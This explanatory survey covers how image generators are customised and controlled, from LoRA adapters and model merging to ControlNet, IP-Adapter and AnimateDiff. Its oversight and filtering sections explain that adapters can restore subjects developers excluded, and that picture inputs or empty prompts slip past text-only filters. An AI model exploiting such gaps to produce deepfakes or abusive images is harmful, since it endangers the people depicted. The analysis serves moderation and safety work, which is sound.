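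Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Text-to-Image Customization* that users can also apply an adapter to a base model other than the one it was made for. The two models must share a design so that their matrices match in size, as Stable Diffusion and a community's retrained version of it do.

Users can load several adapters at once, for instance one for a character and one for a watercolour style. The interface then adds all the changes:

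W′ = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + …

Combining adapters works well for some pairs, but each added adapter increases the risk of two faults. *Modular Customization of Diffusion Models via Blockwise-Parameterized Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) calls them identity interference, in which subjects blend into each other, and identity loss, in which each subject gradually stops looking like itself. Interference arises because people train their adapters separately. *LILAC* (2026) measures the overlap between two adapters' weight changes as ‖ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂‖, which is zero only if the directions they add to a layer's output are at right angles. For adapters of different people it was not zero, and the combined model confused their identities and applied one subject's style to another. Two character adapters may also respond to the same cue, such as the word "person", so that both act on every figure in the picture.

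Turning the sliders down reduces the overlap but weakens each adapter's effect. A common method makes the strengths add up to one, which protects the base model, but *Cached Multi-Lora Composition for Multi-Concept Image Generation* (2025) notes that each adapter then loses some of its character. With four adapters at equal strength, each contributes a quarter of its full change.

Researchers have proposed many remedies. ZipLoRA, an early one, learns a separate strength for each column of the matrices so that a subject and a style interfere less. According to *AutoLoRA* (2025), such methods usually combine only a few fixed adapters and require too much training for a user who wants to pick new ones for every prompt. LILAC builds the picture in passes, with one adapter active in each, instead of adding adapters together. This prevents overlap in the weights however the adapters were trained,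 but on some base models each pass slightly degrades the picture.

### What merging does

The web UI's checkpoint merger, which averages two complete models, follows the same arithmetic. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on Thai language models, treats each fine-tuned model as a shared base plus a change. If the shares λ₁ and λ₂ add up to one, then

λ₁(W + ΔW₁) + λ₂(W + ΔW₂) = W + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂

An equal merge of a landscape model and an anime model therefore contains half of each model's change from the base. *ScoreFusion* (2024) uses this equivalence for two LoRAs on the base model SDXL, where merging the adapters and adding the result to the base gives the same model as merging the two full models. The equivalence also explains why unrelated models merge badly, since they have no common base W to preserve.

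Professional developers also use averaging, but for a different purpose. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a paper on an image generator, reports that test scores kept fluctuating between nearby checkpoints late in training, although the checkpoints' overall abilities were comparable. Averaging several of them gave a more stable final model. Hobbyists usually merge models to mix their looks, and many upload the result for others to merge again. After a few rounds, a model can contain changes from many people, and whoever uploads it may not know what pictures any of them trained on.

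### From research code to a hobby

The first LoRA scripts still required a command line. Training interfaces soon replaced it with a page of boxes and buttons, and could label the pictures automatically. Some sharing sites moved the whole process to their own servers. *Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) describes sites with web-based training, and notes that Civitai users can combine two models there without a powerful computer of their own. Yeh and colleagues wrote that a single site often received thousands of new models in a week. A later case study by the cloud company Runpod, cited in *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), reported that users trained 868,069 LoRAs on Civitai per month. However, Runpod has an interest in showing high demand, and many of those files may never have been published.

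Adapters came to far outnumber complete models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) covers 232,164 items that users published on Civitai between November 2022 and January 2025. Adapters made up 94.04% of them and checkpoints 4.28%. Half of the items were tagged "character" and about a third were tagged "anime".

People make adapters for many ordinary reasons. CTPwiki's *LoRA*, a page from Aarhus University, mentions adapters for a particular genre of manga, black-and-white film noir, and better hands or legible text. Kang and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who make image models for personal interest. One was a hair designer whose model draws Afro hair textures, and another was a physiotherapist who makes teaching materials. Others had made models for 1980s fashion, animal characters and sports memes. Kang and colleagues also describe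 a designer who trains Stable Diffusion on a small set of images to draw buildings in a personal style, which other people can then use. A studio can do the same with its house style, and a shop with a product it wants to show in different settings. The interviews show a range of uses but not how common each is, because the researchers recruited volunteers and chose people who build models for themselves.

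A file that teaches a model an artist's style can help or harm that artist. Gal and colleagues suggested that artists could license their style as a word the model has learned. By November 2022, however, someone had trained a DreamBooth model on a working illustrator's pictures and shared it without asking the illustrator.

### Adapters for newer models

Hu and colleagues designed LoRA for transformers, so it carried over easily when image developers replaced the U-Net with transformers from 2024 onwards. Africa and colleagues examined 63,288 adapters on a large hosting platform in 2026. Among those with a known base model, 68.7% were for the FLUX family, 18.5% for SDXL and its descendants, and 4.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Smaller numbers were made for Qwen-Image, Z-Image and the video model Wan. The mix may differ on other platforms.

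The new models have different matrix sizes and numbers of layers, so old adapters do not fit them and users had to train new ones. The technique has changed little. In the survey, the most common rank was 16, used by nearly half of the adapters whose rank was known. Most adapters changed other layers as well as attention, which is one reason files have grown. Chen and colleagues give a typical file size of 2 to 200 megabytes, which is still small compared with a complete model.

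Some variants try to get more out of the same number of trained values. LoHa, one of the methods in Yeh and colleagues' free software library LyCORIS, multiplies two low-rank products together entry by entry:

ΔW = (B₁A₁) ⊙ (B₂A₂)

If both products have rank 8, the result can have a rank of up to 64, while plain LoRA with the same number of trained values reaches only 16. Whether the higher rank gives better pictures is harder to establish. Yeh and colleagues trained LoRA, LoHa, a third variant and full fine-tuning on 1,706 images of characters, scenes, toys and styles. They saved 234 checkpoints and generated 14,900 pictures from each, almost 3.5 million in all. They warn that comparisons depend heavily on the settings, the subject and the dataset, and that the goals conflict, so a single score would be a poor guide to choosing a method.

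Adapters have also spread to picture editing, where they store a transformation instead of a subject. *Spanning the Visual Analogy Space with a Weight Basis of LoRAs* (2026) collected 18 such adapters that users and companies had made for FLUX Kontext, a model that alters an existing picture on request. Some, for example, turn whatever the picture shows into a plush toy, a marble sculpture or a pencil drawing.

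### What this changed for oversight

Before users could fine-tune models, developers could expect a released model to draw a subject badly or not at all if they kept it out of the training data. Now someone else can train an adapter on pictures of that subject, and anyone with the base model can load it. Filtering the developer's training data, as Black Forest Labs did for FLUX.2 klein, does not remove pictures from the adapter maker's training set. Wagner and Cetinic conclude that cleaning the original datasets has limited effect on harm from personalised models, because users choose their own training pictures and mostly do not disclose them. Africa and colleagues write that harmful fine-tuning can restore abilities that a developer tried to exclude.

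Gal and colleagues' reassurance about identity also became outdated. They were describing a single word vector in August 2022, and later methods reproduced subjects much more closely. By January 2025, about 15% of the adapters that Wagner and Cetinic studied were meant to imitate particular people. Others can also reuse an adapter, unlike a single abusive picture. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most paid requests on Civitai were for LoRAs, and inferred that users want reusable tools as well as finished pictures.

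An adapter doesn't switch off a deployer's filters, and a company that trains adapters on its own servers can also inspect the pictures customers upload for training. For adapters that people make and use at home, the sharing site is the main place where an outsider can intervene, but its operator often has little information about what a file does. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) points out that moderation still relies heavily on the uploader's own description, tags and sample pictures, and that an adapter often changes more than its intended subject. Only 21% of the files in Africa and colleagues' survey contained a detailed record of their training.

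The 19 creators Kang and colleagues interviewed generally supported rules against explicit harm, but had no clear way to verify that a model was safe. They were also unsure how to divide responsibility with the base model's developer and later users, and often relied on their own judgement and community feedback. Six shared their models only through private groups on the chat service Discord, where the operators of public sharing sites cannot review them.

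## Control of pose, layout and likeness by image instead of words

A LoRA can teach a model what a character looks like, but it gives the user little control over the character's position or pose. In early 2023, users mostly had to specify these in words. A prompt for someone reaching up with one hand fits many different pictures, and few people could describe the angle of every joint, even if the model could follow the description. Users kept revising the prompt until a picture came close to what they wanted.

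In February 2023, two research groups published add-ons that take the layout from a picture instead of words. Stanford University released ControlNet, and the Chinese company Tencent and its university partners released T2I-Adapter. In August, another Tencent team published IP-Adapter, which takes the general look of a reference picture, such as its subject and style.

### ControlNet

To make a model follow poses, ControlNet freezes the original weights and trains a copy of part of the denoiser on pictures paired with their poses. Training the whole model further on these pairs would be simpler, but with so little data it could forget much of what it had learned, as in DreamBooth. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) reports that the largest collections for one kind of guidance held about 100,000 pictures, 50,000 times fewer than LAION-5B,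 the source of Stable Diffusion's training pictures.

The denoiser is a series of blocks. Each block takes an array of numbers x and computes a new array, F(x). ControlNet adds a copy of the block, F′, which starts with the same weights but can change during training. The copy also receives c, the guiding picture in numerical form. Two small layers, Z₁ and Z₂, connect the copy to the rest:

y = F(x) + Z₂(F′(x + Z₁(c)))

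Z₁ converts the guiding picture, and the program adds the result to x. The copy processes this sum. Z₂ then converts the copy's output, and the program adds the result to the output of the frozen block.

Z₁ and Z₂ are 1×1 convolutions. At each position in the array, they compute weighted sums of the numbers there and add constants. Zhang and colleagues call them zero convolutions because all their weights and constants start at zero. At the start of training, Z₂ therefore outputs zero whatever the copy does, so y equals F(x) and the model produces exactly the image it would have produced without the add-on. LoRA also has no effect on the model's output at the start of training.

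It may seem that a layer of zeros could never learn. The project's *FAQs* answer this with the simplest possible layer, y = wx + b, where w and b are both zero. Training changes each number according to its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if that number changed. The gradients are

∂y/∂w = x,  ∂y/∂b = 1,  ∂y/∂x = w = 0

The gradient of the output with respect to w is x, not w, so w can change from zero as long as the input isn't zero. If x is 2, the correct output is 1, and w and b both start at 0, the layer outputs 0 and the error is −1. The gradients of the loss ½(y − 1)² are then −2 for w and −1 for b. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives w = 0.2 and b = 0.1, and the output rises from 0 to 0.5.

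The third gradient, ∂y/∂x, is zero while w is zero, so no training signal passes through the layer to whatever comes before it, and only Z₂ changes in the first step. From the second step on, Z₂'s weights are no longer zero, so the signal reaches the copy and Z₁, and they start to learn too.

Stable Diffusion's denoiser has 25 blocks. Twelve shrink the array, one sits in the middle and twelve enlarge it again. ControlNet copies the first 13 blocks and adds their outputs to the middle block and to the shortcuts that carry data from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. On an A100 GPU, training Stable Diffusion with a ControlNet took about 23% more memory and 34% more time per step than training it without one.

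During training, Zhang and colleagues replaced half the prompts with empty text so that the copy would learn to recognise what a guiding picture showed without a description. For thousands of steps, the model's output did not follow the guiding pictures. It then suddenly began to, usually before step 10,000. In one run, this happened at step 6,133.

### From a photograph to a new picture

To generate an astronaut in the same pose as a dancer in a photograph, a pose detector first has to find the dancer's joints. Zhang and colleagues used OpenPose, which builds on the method in *Realtime Multi-Person 2D Pose Estimation using Part Affinity Fields* (Cao, Simon and colleagues, 2016). That method uses a network to predict both where body parts are and which ones belong together, so that one person's arm is not assigned to another. It works in real time however many people are in the picture, and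 it placed first in a 2016 competition for locating points on the body.

The program draws the detected joints as a stick figure, the skeleton. A small four-layer network reduces this 512 by 512 picture to a 64 by 64 array, matching the latent's height and width. The user types "astronaut", and generation begins from random noise as usual. In each round, the copy receives the noisy latent, the encoded prompt, the noise level and the skeleton, and its 13 outputs alter the denoiser's estimate. After 20 rounds, the default in these experiments, the decoder produces an astronaut with the dancer's posture.

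The dancer's face, clothes and surroundings do not appear, because the skeleton doesn't contain them. Other guiding pictures contain more information, such as an edge map, which keeps the outlines of a face and a costume, or a depth map, which records how far each part of the scene is from the camera. *Posex*, an add-on for AUTOMATIC1111's web UI, lets users set a pose without a photograph by dragging a figure's joints into place and turning the camera around it.

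A program can combine several ControlNets, for example one for pose and one for depth, by adding their outputs. If it uses a ControlNet for only the first half of the rounds, the picture follows the guide loosely. The copy can also misidentify what a guide shows. In one example, it seems to have treated a drawing as farmland seen from above, and the prompt "a glass of water" could not correct this.

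### What the ControlNet tests found

Each kind of guidance needed its own training. The supplement by Zhang and colleagues lists very different amounts of data:

| Guiding picture | Training pictures | Computing time on A100 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Edges (Canny method) | 3 million | 600 hours |
| Depth | 3 million | 500 hours |
| Cartoon line drawing | 1 million | 300 hours |
| Human pose (OpenPose) | 200,000 | 300 hours |
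| Direction of each surface | 25,000 | 100 hours |
| Labelled regions, such as wall or bed | 20,000 | 200 hours |

In a separate test of how much data was necessary, a ControlNet trained on only 1,000 pictures could still produce a recognisable lion.

Twelve people, two of whom had artistic or design knowledge, ranked pictures that five methods had made from 20 sketches, with 5 as the best rank. ControlNet averaged 4.22 for quality and 4.28 for faithfulness to the sketch. ControlNet-lite, which replaces each copied block with a single small layer, averaged 3.93 and 4.09. The best scores among the outside methods were 3.21 and 3.28. The gap between the two ControlNets is no larger than the spread in the rankings, so this study alone hardly justifies copying half the denoiser. The example pictures are stronger evidence, because the full version succeeded when the prompt was empty or did not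 name the object, and the lite version failed. Replacing the zero convolutions with randomly initialised ones made ControlNet about as weak as the lite version.

Another test used maps that label each region of a scene. The researchers generated pictures from the maps, had a separate program label the regions of those pictures, and measured how much the new labels overlapped with the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. ControlNet scored 0.35, and the other methods scored between 0.21 and 0.32. Real photographs scored only 0.58 because the labelling program makes mistakes, but ControlNet's layouts were still some way from exact.

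Training a ControlNet took far less data and computing power than Stability AI had used for a similar model, which affects who can build such tools. Stability AI had trained a version of Stable Diffusion 2 to follow depth maps, using more than 12 million pictures and thousands of hours on a cluster of data-centre cards. Zhang and colleagues trained a ControlNet for the same task with 200,000 pictures in five days on one RTX 3090 Ti, a gaming card. They showed the twelve participants examples from both models, then asked which model had made each of 200 new pictures. The participants were right 52% of the time, about as often as they would be by guessing.

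ControlNet scored worse than plain Stable Diffusion on FID, at 15.27 against 6.09 (lower is better). The researchers argue that FID alone is misleading here, since an add-on that did nothing would match plain Stable Diffusion's score.

### T2I-Adapter

In *T2I-Adapter*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2023) started from the idea that Stable Diffusion could already draw unusual structures and only needed more precise directions. It handled some prompts badly, such as one for a car with wings. If an add-on only has to translate a guiding picture into a form the denoiser already uses, it can be much smaller than half a denoiser. Their add-on has about 77 million parameters and takes up about 300 megabytes.

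It is a separate small network that reads the guiding picture and produces arrays at four sizes, matching those in the shrinking half of the denoiser. The program adds them there:

new array at size i = denoiser's array at size i + adapter's array at size i

The adapter doesn't receive the noisy latent or the noise level, so it runs once per picture and the program reuses its output. ControlNet's copy has to run again in every round. When a user combines several adapters, the program multiplies each one's output by a strength and adds the results. Users have to find good strengths by hand, which Mou and colleagues list as a limitation.

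They also tested when guidance matters by dividing generation into three stages and applying the adapter in only one stage at a time. Guidance in the middle and late stages had little effect, because the early stage largely determines the picture's content. They therefore trained the adapter mostly on early, noisy stages. Otherwise its guidance was weak, especially for colour.

Training took less than three days on four V100 cards, using 164,000 pictures for sketches and labelled regions, and 600,000 for poses, depth and colour. On 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday scenes, FID improved from 24.68 for Stable Diffusion with text alone to 17.36 with sketches and 16.78 with labelled regions. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the sketches and region maps describe the photographs used for comparison and so gave the guided model more information about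 them than a caption does.

Guidance improved FID in this test but worsened it in ControlNet's. The two groups used different pictures and settings, so we can't tell from their numbers which add-on is better. Zhang and colleagues show pictures from both methods side by side but leave T2I-Adapter out of their scored comparisons.

Mou and colleagues also made versions of T2I-Adapter with 18 million and 5 million parameters, and found that even the smallest could follow a sketch. They used the 18-million version for colour, which needs less precise control. T2I-Adapter and ControlNet can both work with community models that share a base with the model they were trained on. AnimateDiff, a later add-on, adds motion in a similar way, by training a new part around a frozen model.

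### IP-Adapter

A skeleton or sketch does not specify colours, materials or a character's appearance. According to the survey *Efficient Diffusion Models* (2025), Tencent's T2I-Adapter add-on guides structure, while its IP-Adapter add-on carries over visual details from a reference picture.

Some developers had earlier retrained all of Stable Diffusion to accept a picture in place of text, but their models largely lost the ability to follow a prompt. Earlier add-ons mixed features of the picture with the encoded prompt and sent both through the model's cross-attention layers. *IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this loses detail because the matrices in those layers were trained to process text.

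IP-Adapter gives the picture its own matrices. CLIP's image half turns the reference picture into an embedding, and a small network converts that into four vectors of the same kind as those for the prompt. In each of Stable Diffusion's 16 cross-attention layers, two new matrices compute keys K′ and values V′ from these vectors. The queries Q stay the same, and the program adds the two results:

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V + λ·softmax(QK′ᵀ/√d)·V′

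The first part is the ordinary response to the prompt and the second is the response to the picture. The user sets λ. If the prompt contributes 0.40 and the picture 0.10, the total is 0.50 at λ = 1 and 0.45 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0 the picture has no effect. The user can also leave the prompt empty and work from the picture alone.

Training changed 22 million parameters and used about ten million pictures with captions. Ye and colleagues then generated four pictures for each of COCO's 5,000 validation photographs and measured how closely the results resembled the reference, using the similarity of CLIP embeddings:

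| Method | Parameters trained | Similarity to reference |
|---|---|---|
| Open unCLIP, trained from scratch | 893 million | 0.858 |
| IP-Adapter | 22 million | 0.828 |
| SD unCLIP, fully retrained Stable Diffusion | 870 million | 0.810 |
| Uni-ControlNet, an earlier add-on | 47 million | 0.736 |
| T2I-Adapter, style version | 39 million | 0.648 |
| ControlNet Shuffle | 361 million | 0.616 |

IP-Adapter matched the score of a fully retrained model with about a fortieth of the trained parameters. However, the score comes from one version of CLIP, and IP-Adapter encodes the reference image with another. Details that CLIP tends to miss, such as exact shapes, could be missing from the generated image without lowering the score much.

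Ye and colleagues write that their adapter reproduces content and style but can't match a specific subject as closely as textual inversion or DreamBooth. A second version, using 16 vectors with finer detail, came closer to the reference image but also copied its layout, so its outputs varied less. Adding a separate pose restored some variety.

IP-Adapter also removes the need for a separate trained file for each person, which an outsider could find and a sharing site could remove. It uses one general file for everybody, and the likeness comes from a picture that the user supplies when generating and can keep private.

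### How ControlNet reached ordinary users

The research code was of little use to people who did not program. A programmer known as Mikubill made the extension *ControlNet for Stable Diffusion WebUI*, which brought ControlNet into AUTOMATIC1111's interface and also supports T2I-Adapter. According to SourcePulse's catalogue entry *sd-webui-controlnet*, the extension applies a ControlNet while the model runs, without merging any files. The entry counted 17,736 GitHub stars for the project. The extension also includes many of the detectors. A user can load a photograph, choose the kind of guidance and generate a picture on one page.

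The next version, ControlNet 1.1, reduced each file from 5.71 to 1.45 gigabytes, according to a tutorial by the blog Weird Wonderful AI Art. That is about the size expected for the added network alone, since 361 million numbers at four bytes each come to 1.44 gigabytes. The older files had probably included a copy of the base model. Lvmin Zhang aimed for version 1.1 to give better results in at least 80% of cases and similar ones in the rest. The old version remains available on the archive page *sd-webui-controlnet* so that users can check this.

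Users still needed a separate file for each kind of guidance, and files for the six kinds in the table above would fill nearly 9 gigabytes at the smaller size. As with LoRAs, every new family of base models also needed new files. *OmniControlNet* (2024) set out to handle several kinds of guidance with a single model.

### Control built into the model

Developers then began to train models that accept guiding pictures without an add-on. *More Consistent Characters and Styles* describes how FLUX.1 Kontext, from Black Forest Labs, can put the same character into a new scene with a new action. In November 2025 Black Forest Labs (2025) released FLUX.2 [dev], an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that can generate and edit pictures, using several input pictures at once. The product page *FLUX.2* lists pose guidance and up to ten reference pictures among the family's features.

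In its guide to poses and layouts, Black Forest Labs explains that FLUX.2 uses reference pictures and written instructions in place of special ControlNet inputs. The user can supply one picture of a person and another of a pose, and write which features to take from each. For a more complex scene, the user can arrange cut-out pictures in a rough collage, and the model takes the layout from their positions. The company recommends simple poses with visible limbs, and instructions that name the arm position, stance and tilt of the head instead of asking for "the pose".

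Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image* describes a canvas on which users position the elements of a picture by drawing boxes for them. Users can also edit a finished picture one box at a time, leaving the rest unchanged. Runware, which sells access to FLUX 3, explains that each box goes into the prompt as a name with coordinates from 0 to 1,000. On a picture 2,000 pixels wide, a horizontal coordinate of 250 corresponds to pixel 500.

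Other developers have added similar controls. Adobe lets users of its Firefly image model guide the layout with rough sketches or composition references, and adjust how closely the result follows them. The research model *ConsistCompose* (2026) also takes coordinates and has a separate guidance scale for them, with a recommended value between 0.6 and 3.0 for generating from text. Higher values make the model follow the layout more closely but reduce variety, much as raising ordinary guidance does.

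For many everyday tasks, this makes a separate add-on unnecessary. Someone who wants a product on a different table can ask for it in a sentence, without choosing a detector or downloading a ControlNet. But a general model has to infer what the user wants from a reference picture and may copy the clothing along with the pose, while a skeleton contains only the pose. This may be why someone trained *RefControl Flux Kontext*, a LoRA that makes FLUX.1 Kontext follow a pose map while keeping the appearance of a reference picture. Kontext could already edit from references, so at least some users wanted more exact control than it offered, though the LoRA's existence doesn't show how much better it works.

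Add-ons also remain useful where general models offer little. *Text2Thermal*, a September 2026 system for generating thermal-camera images, uses a ControlNet because a text description does not specify where things are in the scene. Add-ons also help when hardware is limited. Black Forest Labs provides a compressed FLUX.2 [dev] for gaming cards, but at one byte per parameter its weights still take up about 32 gigabytes, far more than an older base model with a ControlNet needs. Hosted services may also offer fewer settings. Black Forest Labs notes in its FLUX 3 prompt reference that there are no fields for a seed, a negative prompt or guidance.

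### Filters when part of the request is a picture

A prompt filter that reads only text misses any part of a request that is a picture. ControlNet and IP-Adapter can both work with an empty prompt, which leaves such a filter nothing to check. Reference editing usually involves a written instruction, but its meaning depends on the pictures. For example, a request to give the person in the first picture the pose from the second could be for a clothing catalogue or an abusive image. FLUX 3's boxes are easier to check because their names and coordinates are text, though any accompanying reference pictures are not.

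A deployer can check the pictures that users upload, refusing sexual images, comparing uploads with records of known CSAM, and looking for children or well-known faces. These checks are less useful for ordinary portraits, because someone planning to make NCII may upload the same kind of photograph as someone who wants a new profile picture, and the image doesn't show whether the person in it consented. Guiding maps are even harder to check. A pose skeleton has no face, skin or clothing, so a classifier trained on photographs has little to judge. If the service runs the pose detector itself, it can check the original photograph first, but when a user poses the skeleton by hand, there is no photograph to check.

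An output filter works the same way whether the request came as words, a pose skeleton or a reference image. It can also catch a harmful result that comes from two harmless inputs. But on its own it usually can't tell whether a realistic face belongs to a private person or is invented, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes that Rando and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion's filter.

A service can learn more by using both checks together than by using either alone. If the output is sexual and its face matches one in an uploaded photograph, the picture probably shows a real person, and the service can block it without knowing who that person is. This would also block adults who upload pictures of themselves, unless the service can confirm their consent. The deployer would also have to analyse faces, which raises privacy questions.

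Deployers may leave some of the decision to their customers. Cloudflare's page for a hosted model, *FLUX.2 [max] (Black Forest Labs)*, lists a limit of eight reference pictures per request and a strictness setting from 0, the strictest, to 5, with a default of 2. A business that builds an app on the service can choose a looser setting than the default. An audit of image-editing demos has examined how many deployers check pictures at all.

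Building image control into the model also gives its developer a better chance to put safeguards for image inputs in the weights. Such safeguards matter most for home use. The same weights process the prompt and the reference images, so the developer can test harmful combinations before release and train the model against them. Black Forest Labs reports measures against CSAM and NCII in the model files of *FLUX.2 dev*, as it did for klein. Stable Diffusion's developers could not have tested it with ControlNet or IP-Adapter before release, because other people created both later.

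## Animation: adding motion to a still-image model

Stable Diffusion generates each picture separately, so details can change between the frames of an animation even when ControlNet sets the character's pose. If someone generates 24 pictures of a dancer for one second of film, the dancer's coat may have five buttons in one frame and six in the next. In 2022 the program Deforum carried details from frame to frame by using each frame as the starting point for the next. In 2023 AnimateDiff generated all the frames of a clip together.

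### Deforum

Deforum is both a program and the community of developers, enthusiasts and artists behind it. The program builds on image-to-image generation, in which the model starts from an existing picture instead of pure noise. As McCormick (2022) explains, the program covers the picture with noise, and the model then "recovers" something that looks much like the original.

The guide to version 0.5, foxxie and huemin's *Quick Guide to Deforum v05* (2022), describes the settings that control this process. For each new frame, the program does the following:

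1. It moves the previous frame slightly, by shifting, rotating or enlarging it. In 3D mode it first estimates how far away each part of the scene is, and warps the frame to imitate a moving camera.
2. It pulls the colours back towards those of the first frame and adds a little grain, which encourages new detail.
3. It partly covers the frame with noise and runs the denoiser for some of the usual rounds.
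4. It saves the result and uses it as the starting point for the next frame.

The user sets a strength s between 0 and 1. If a full picture takes N rounds, each later frame takes N − sN rounds, so with 50 rounds and a strength of 0.6, each takes 50 − 30 = 20. At a strength of 0, each frame is an unrelated picture, and at 1 the program only moves the previous one. Users can also schedule prompts by frame number. In the guide's example, the prompt is for an apple until frame 20 and then for a banana, which gradually replaces the apple.

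The flicker comes from the third step. The added noise hides fine detail, such as the veins of a leaf, and the denoiser has to generate it again. The seed normally changes with every frame, so the denoiser starts from different random noise each time, and it has no record of the leaf from two frames earlier. The leaf therefore changes a little in every frame and shimmers in playback. Keeping the same seed does not help, since foxxie and huemin warn that this "overblooms" the picture.

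Raising the strength reduces flicker but limits how much new content the model can draw. Another setting redraws only one frame in every two to eight and fills the gaps with moved and blended copies. This smooths the motion, but high values can fill the frame with streaks.

### How AnimateDiff connects the frames

*AnimateDiff* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) added a motion module to Stable Diffusion, a set of layers that pass information between frames. All the frames start as noise and go through the denoiser together, so a frame can depend on later frames as well as earlier ones.

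Inside the denoiser, the clip is an array with five dimensions, b × c × f × h × w. Here b is the number of clips, c the count of numbers at each position, f the number of frames, and h and w the height and width. Stable Diffusion's own layers have no dimension for time, so the program rearranges the array before each kind of layer:

image layers: (b·f) × c × h × w

motion layers: (b·h·w) × f × c

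A clip of 16 frames at 512 by 512 pixels has a latent with 64 × 64 positions per frame. The image layers process the 16 frames separately, each as a still image. The motion layers receive 64 × 64 = 4,096 sequences, one for each position, and each sequence contains that position's 16 vectors in order of time. Rearranging the latent only changes which numbers a layer processes together.

The motion layers work like the image model's cross-attention, but take the keys and values from the clip's frames instead of the prompt. At a position on the dancer's coat, the layer compares the query from frame 5 with the keys from all 16 frames and mixes their values according to how well the keys match. This helps keep the coat's colour and buttons consistent across the clip. Attention ignores order, so the module also adds a code for each frame's place in the clip. When the researchers replaced attention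 with convolution, another common type of layer, all the frames came out identical.

### Training on video without copying its faults

Guo and colleagues trained the module on WebVid-10M, a collection of captioned videos. Many of its frames are blurred or watermarked, and a module trained directly on them would learn these faults along with the motion. The researchers therefore first trained a LoRA, called the domain adapter, on single frames. At full strength, this adapter makes the model imitate the look of the videos.

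In the second stage, they froze Stable Diffusion and the adapter and trained only the motion module, on clips of 16 frames. The adapter already accounted for the watermarks, so the module could learn movement instead. The module's output layers started at zero, like ControlNet's connecting layers, so it had no effect at first. When generating, the user can leave the adapter out or reduce its strength. In the researchers' test, the watermark faded and the picture improved as the adapter's strength fell from 1 to 0.

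The optional third stage trains a MotionLoRA, a small adapter for the motion module that adds one kind of movement, such as a zoom. The researchers made zoom examples by gradually tightening or widening the crop of ordinary videos. Training took one to two hours and worked with 50 videos, but quality fell sharply with only five. Guo and colleagues later released eight MotionLoRAs for camera movements. Each is 74 megabytes, while the motion module they adapt is 1.7 gigabytes and has 453 million parameters.

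Because the image model stays frozen during training, the finished module also works with fine-tuned versions of that model. A user can insert the module into a community anime or oil-painting model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generate animations without further training.

### How well it worked

The researchers compared AnimateDiff with two earlier methods that could also animate fine-tuned models. Ten people ranked the three clips in each of 20 sets, with 3 as the best rank. The researchers also calculated scores from CLIP embeddings.

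| | Text2Video-Zero | Tune-a-Video | AnimateDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: follows the prompt | 1.620 | 2.180 | 2.210 |
| People: keeps the model's style | 2.620 | 1.100 | 2.280 |
| People: smooth motion | 1.560 | 1.615 | 2.825 |
| CLIP: follows the prompt | 32.04 | 35.98 | 31.39 |
| CLIP: keeps the model's style | 84.84 | 80.68 | 87.29 |
| CLIP: smooth motion | 96.57 | 97.42 | 98.00 |

Participants gave AnimateDiff a clear advantage in smoothness. They ranked it barely above Tune-a-Video for matching the prompt, and its CLIP score for this was the lowest. They ranked Text2Video-Zero higher for keeping the fine-tuned model's style, but AnimateDiff had the higher CLIP score. The CLIP score for smoothness is weak evidence because it measures how similar the frames are to each other, so a clip with no motion would score highest. With only ten participants, the small differences in the other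 human rankings are also weak evidence.

Guo and colleagues still listed small but noticeable flickering as a limitation of the method's third version. The 16-frame clips were also short, lasting two-thirds of a second at cinema's 24 frames a second.

### Combining motion, poses and characters

ControlNet works with AnimateDiff because it acts on the image layers, which process frames separately. The user supplies one guiding picture per frame. Guo and colleagues extracted depth maps from a video and used them to generate a new clip that followed its movements, with no additional training. Pose skeletons work the same way. If a user films a dance and runs a pose detector on each frame, ControlNet applies each pose to the corresponding new frame, and the motion module keeps the dancer's appearance consistent across frames.

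The same clip can use an ordinary LoRA for the character and a MotionLoRA for the camera. They change different weights, the first in the image layers and the second in the motion module. Users can also combine MotionLoRAs, for instance to zoom out while the camera rolls. SparseCtrl, a later addition from the same team, needs guidance for only a few frames, such as a single picture to animate or sketches for selected moments.

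Volunteers added AnimateDiff support to AUTOMATIC1111's web UI and ComfyUI. *AnimateDiff Model Checkpoints for A1111 SD WebUI* contains the files for the web UI, including MotionLoRAs. These go in the same folder as other LoRAs, so people who already used LoRAs for still images had little new to learn.

### Open video models take over

From 2024, developers released open-weight models trained from the start to make video. A chronology on the blog youngju.dev places CogVideoX and Tencent's HunyuanVideo in the second half of 2024, Alibaba's Wan 2.1 in the first half of 2025, and the open release of Lightricks' LTX-2 in early 2026. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* ranks HunyuanVideo 1.5, Wan 2.2 and LTX-2 above OpenAI's original Sora, a closed model, for text-to-video.

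The leading open video model in late November 2026 was H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* ranks models that make video with sound from text, using people's choices between pairs of clips. H3 scored 1,159 points, Pika H3 Flex 1,124 and the two versions of LTX-2.5 about 939. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 220-point lead means people should prefer H3's clip to LTX-2.5's about 78% of the time. On its *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which ranks models that animate a given picture, H3 scored 1,133 and Video Rebirth's Hyperflow H3 scored 1,120, too close to rank with confidence. Judging by their names, Pika and Video Rebirth appear to have built their models on MiniMax's.

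Open models have also come close to the best closed ones. In August, H3 was seven points behind ByteDance's closed Seedance 2.0 in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. According to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*, H3 was also the first open model to top one of Artificial Analysis' video rankings, the one for editing.

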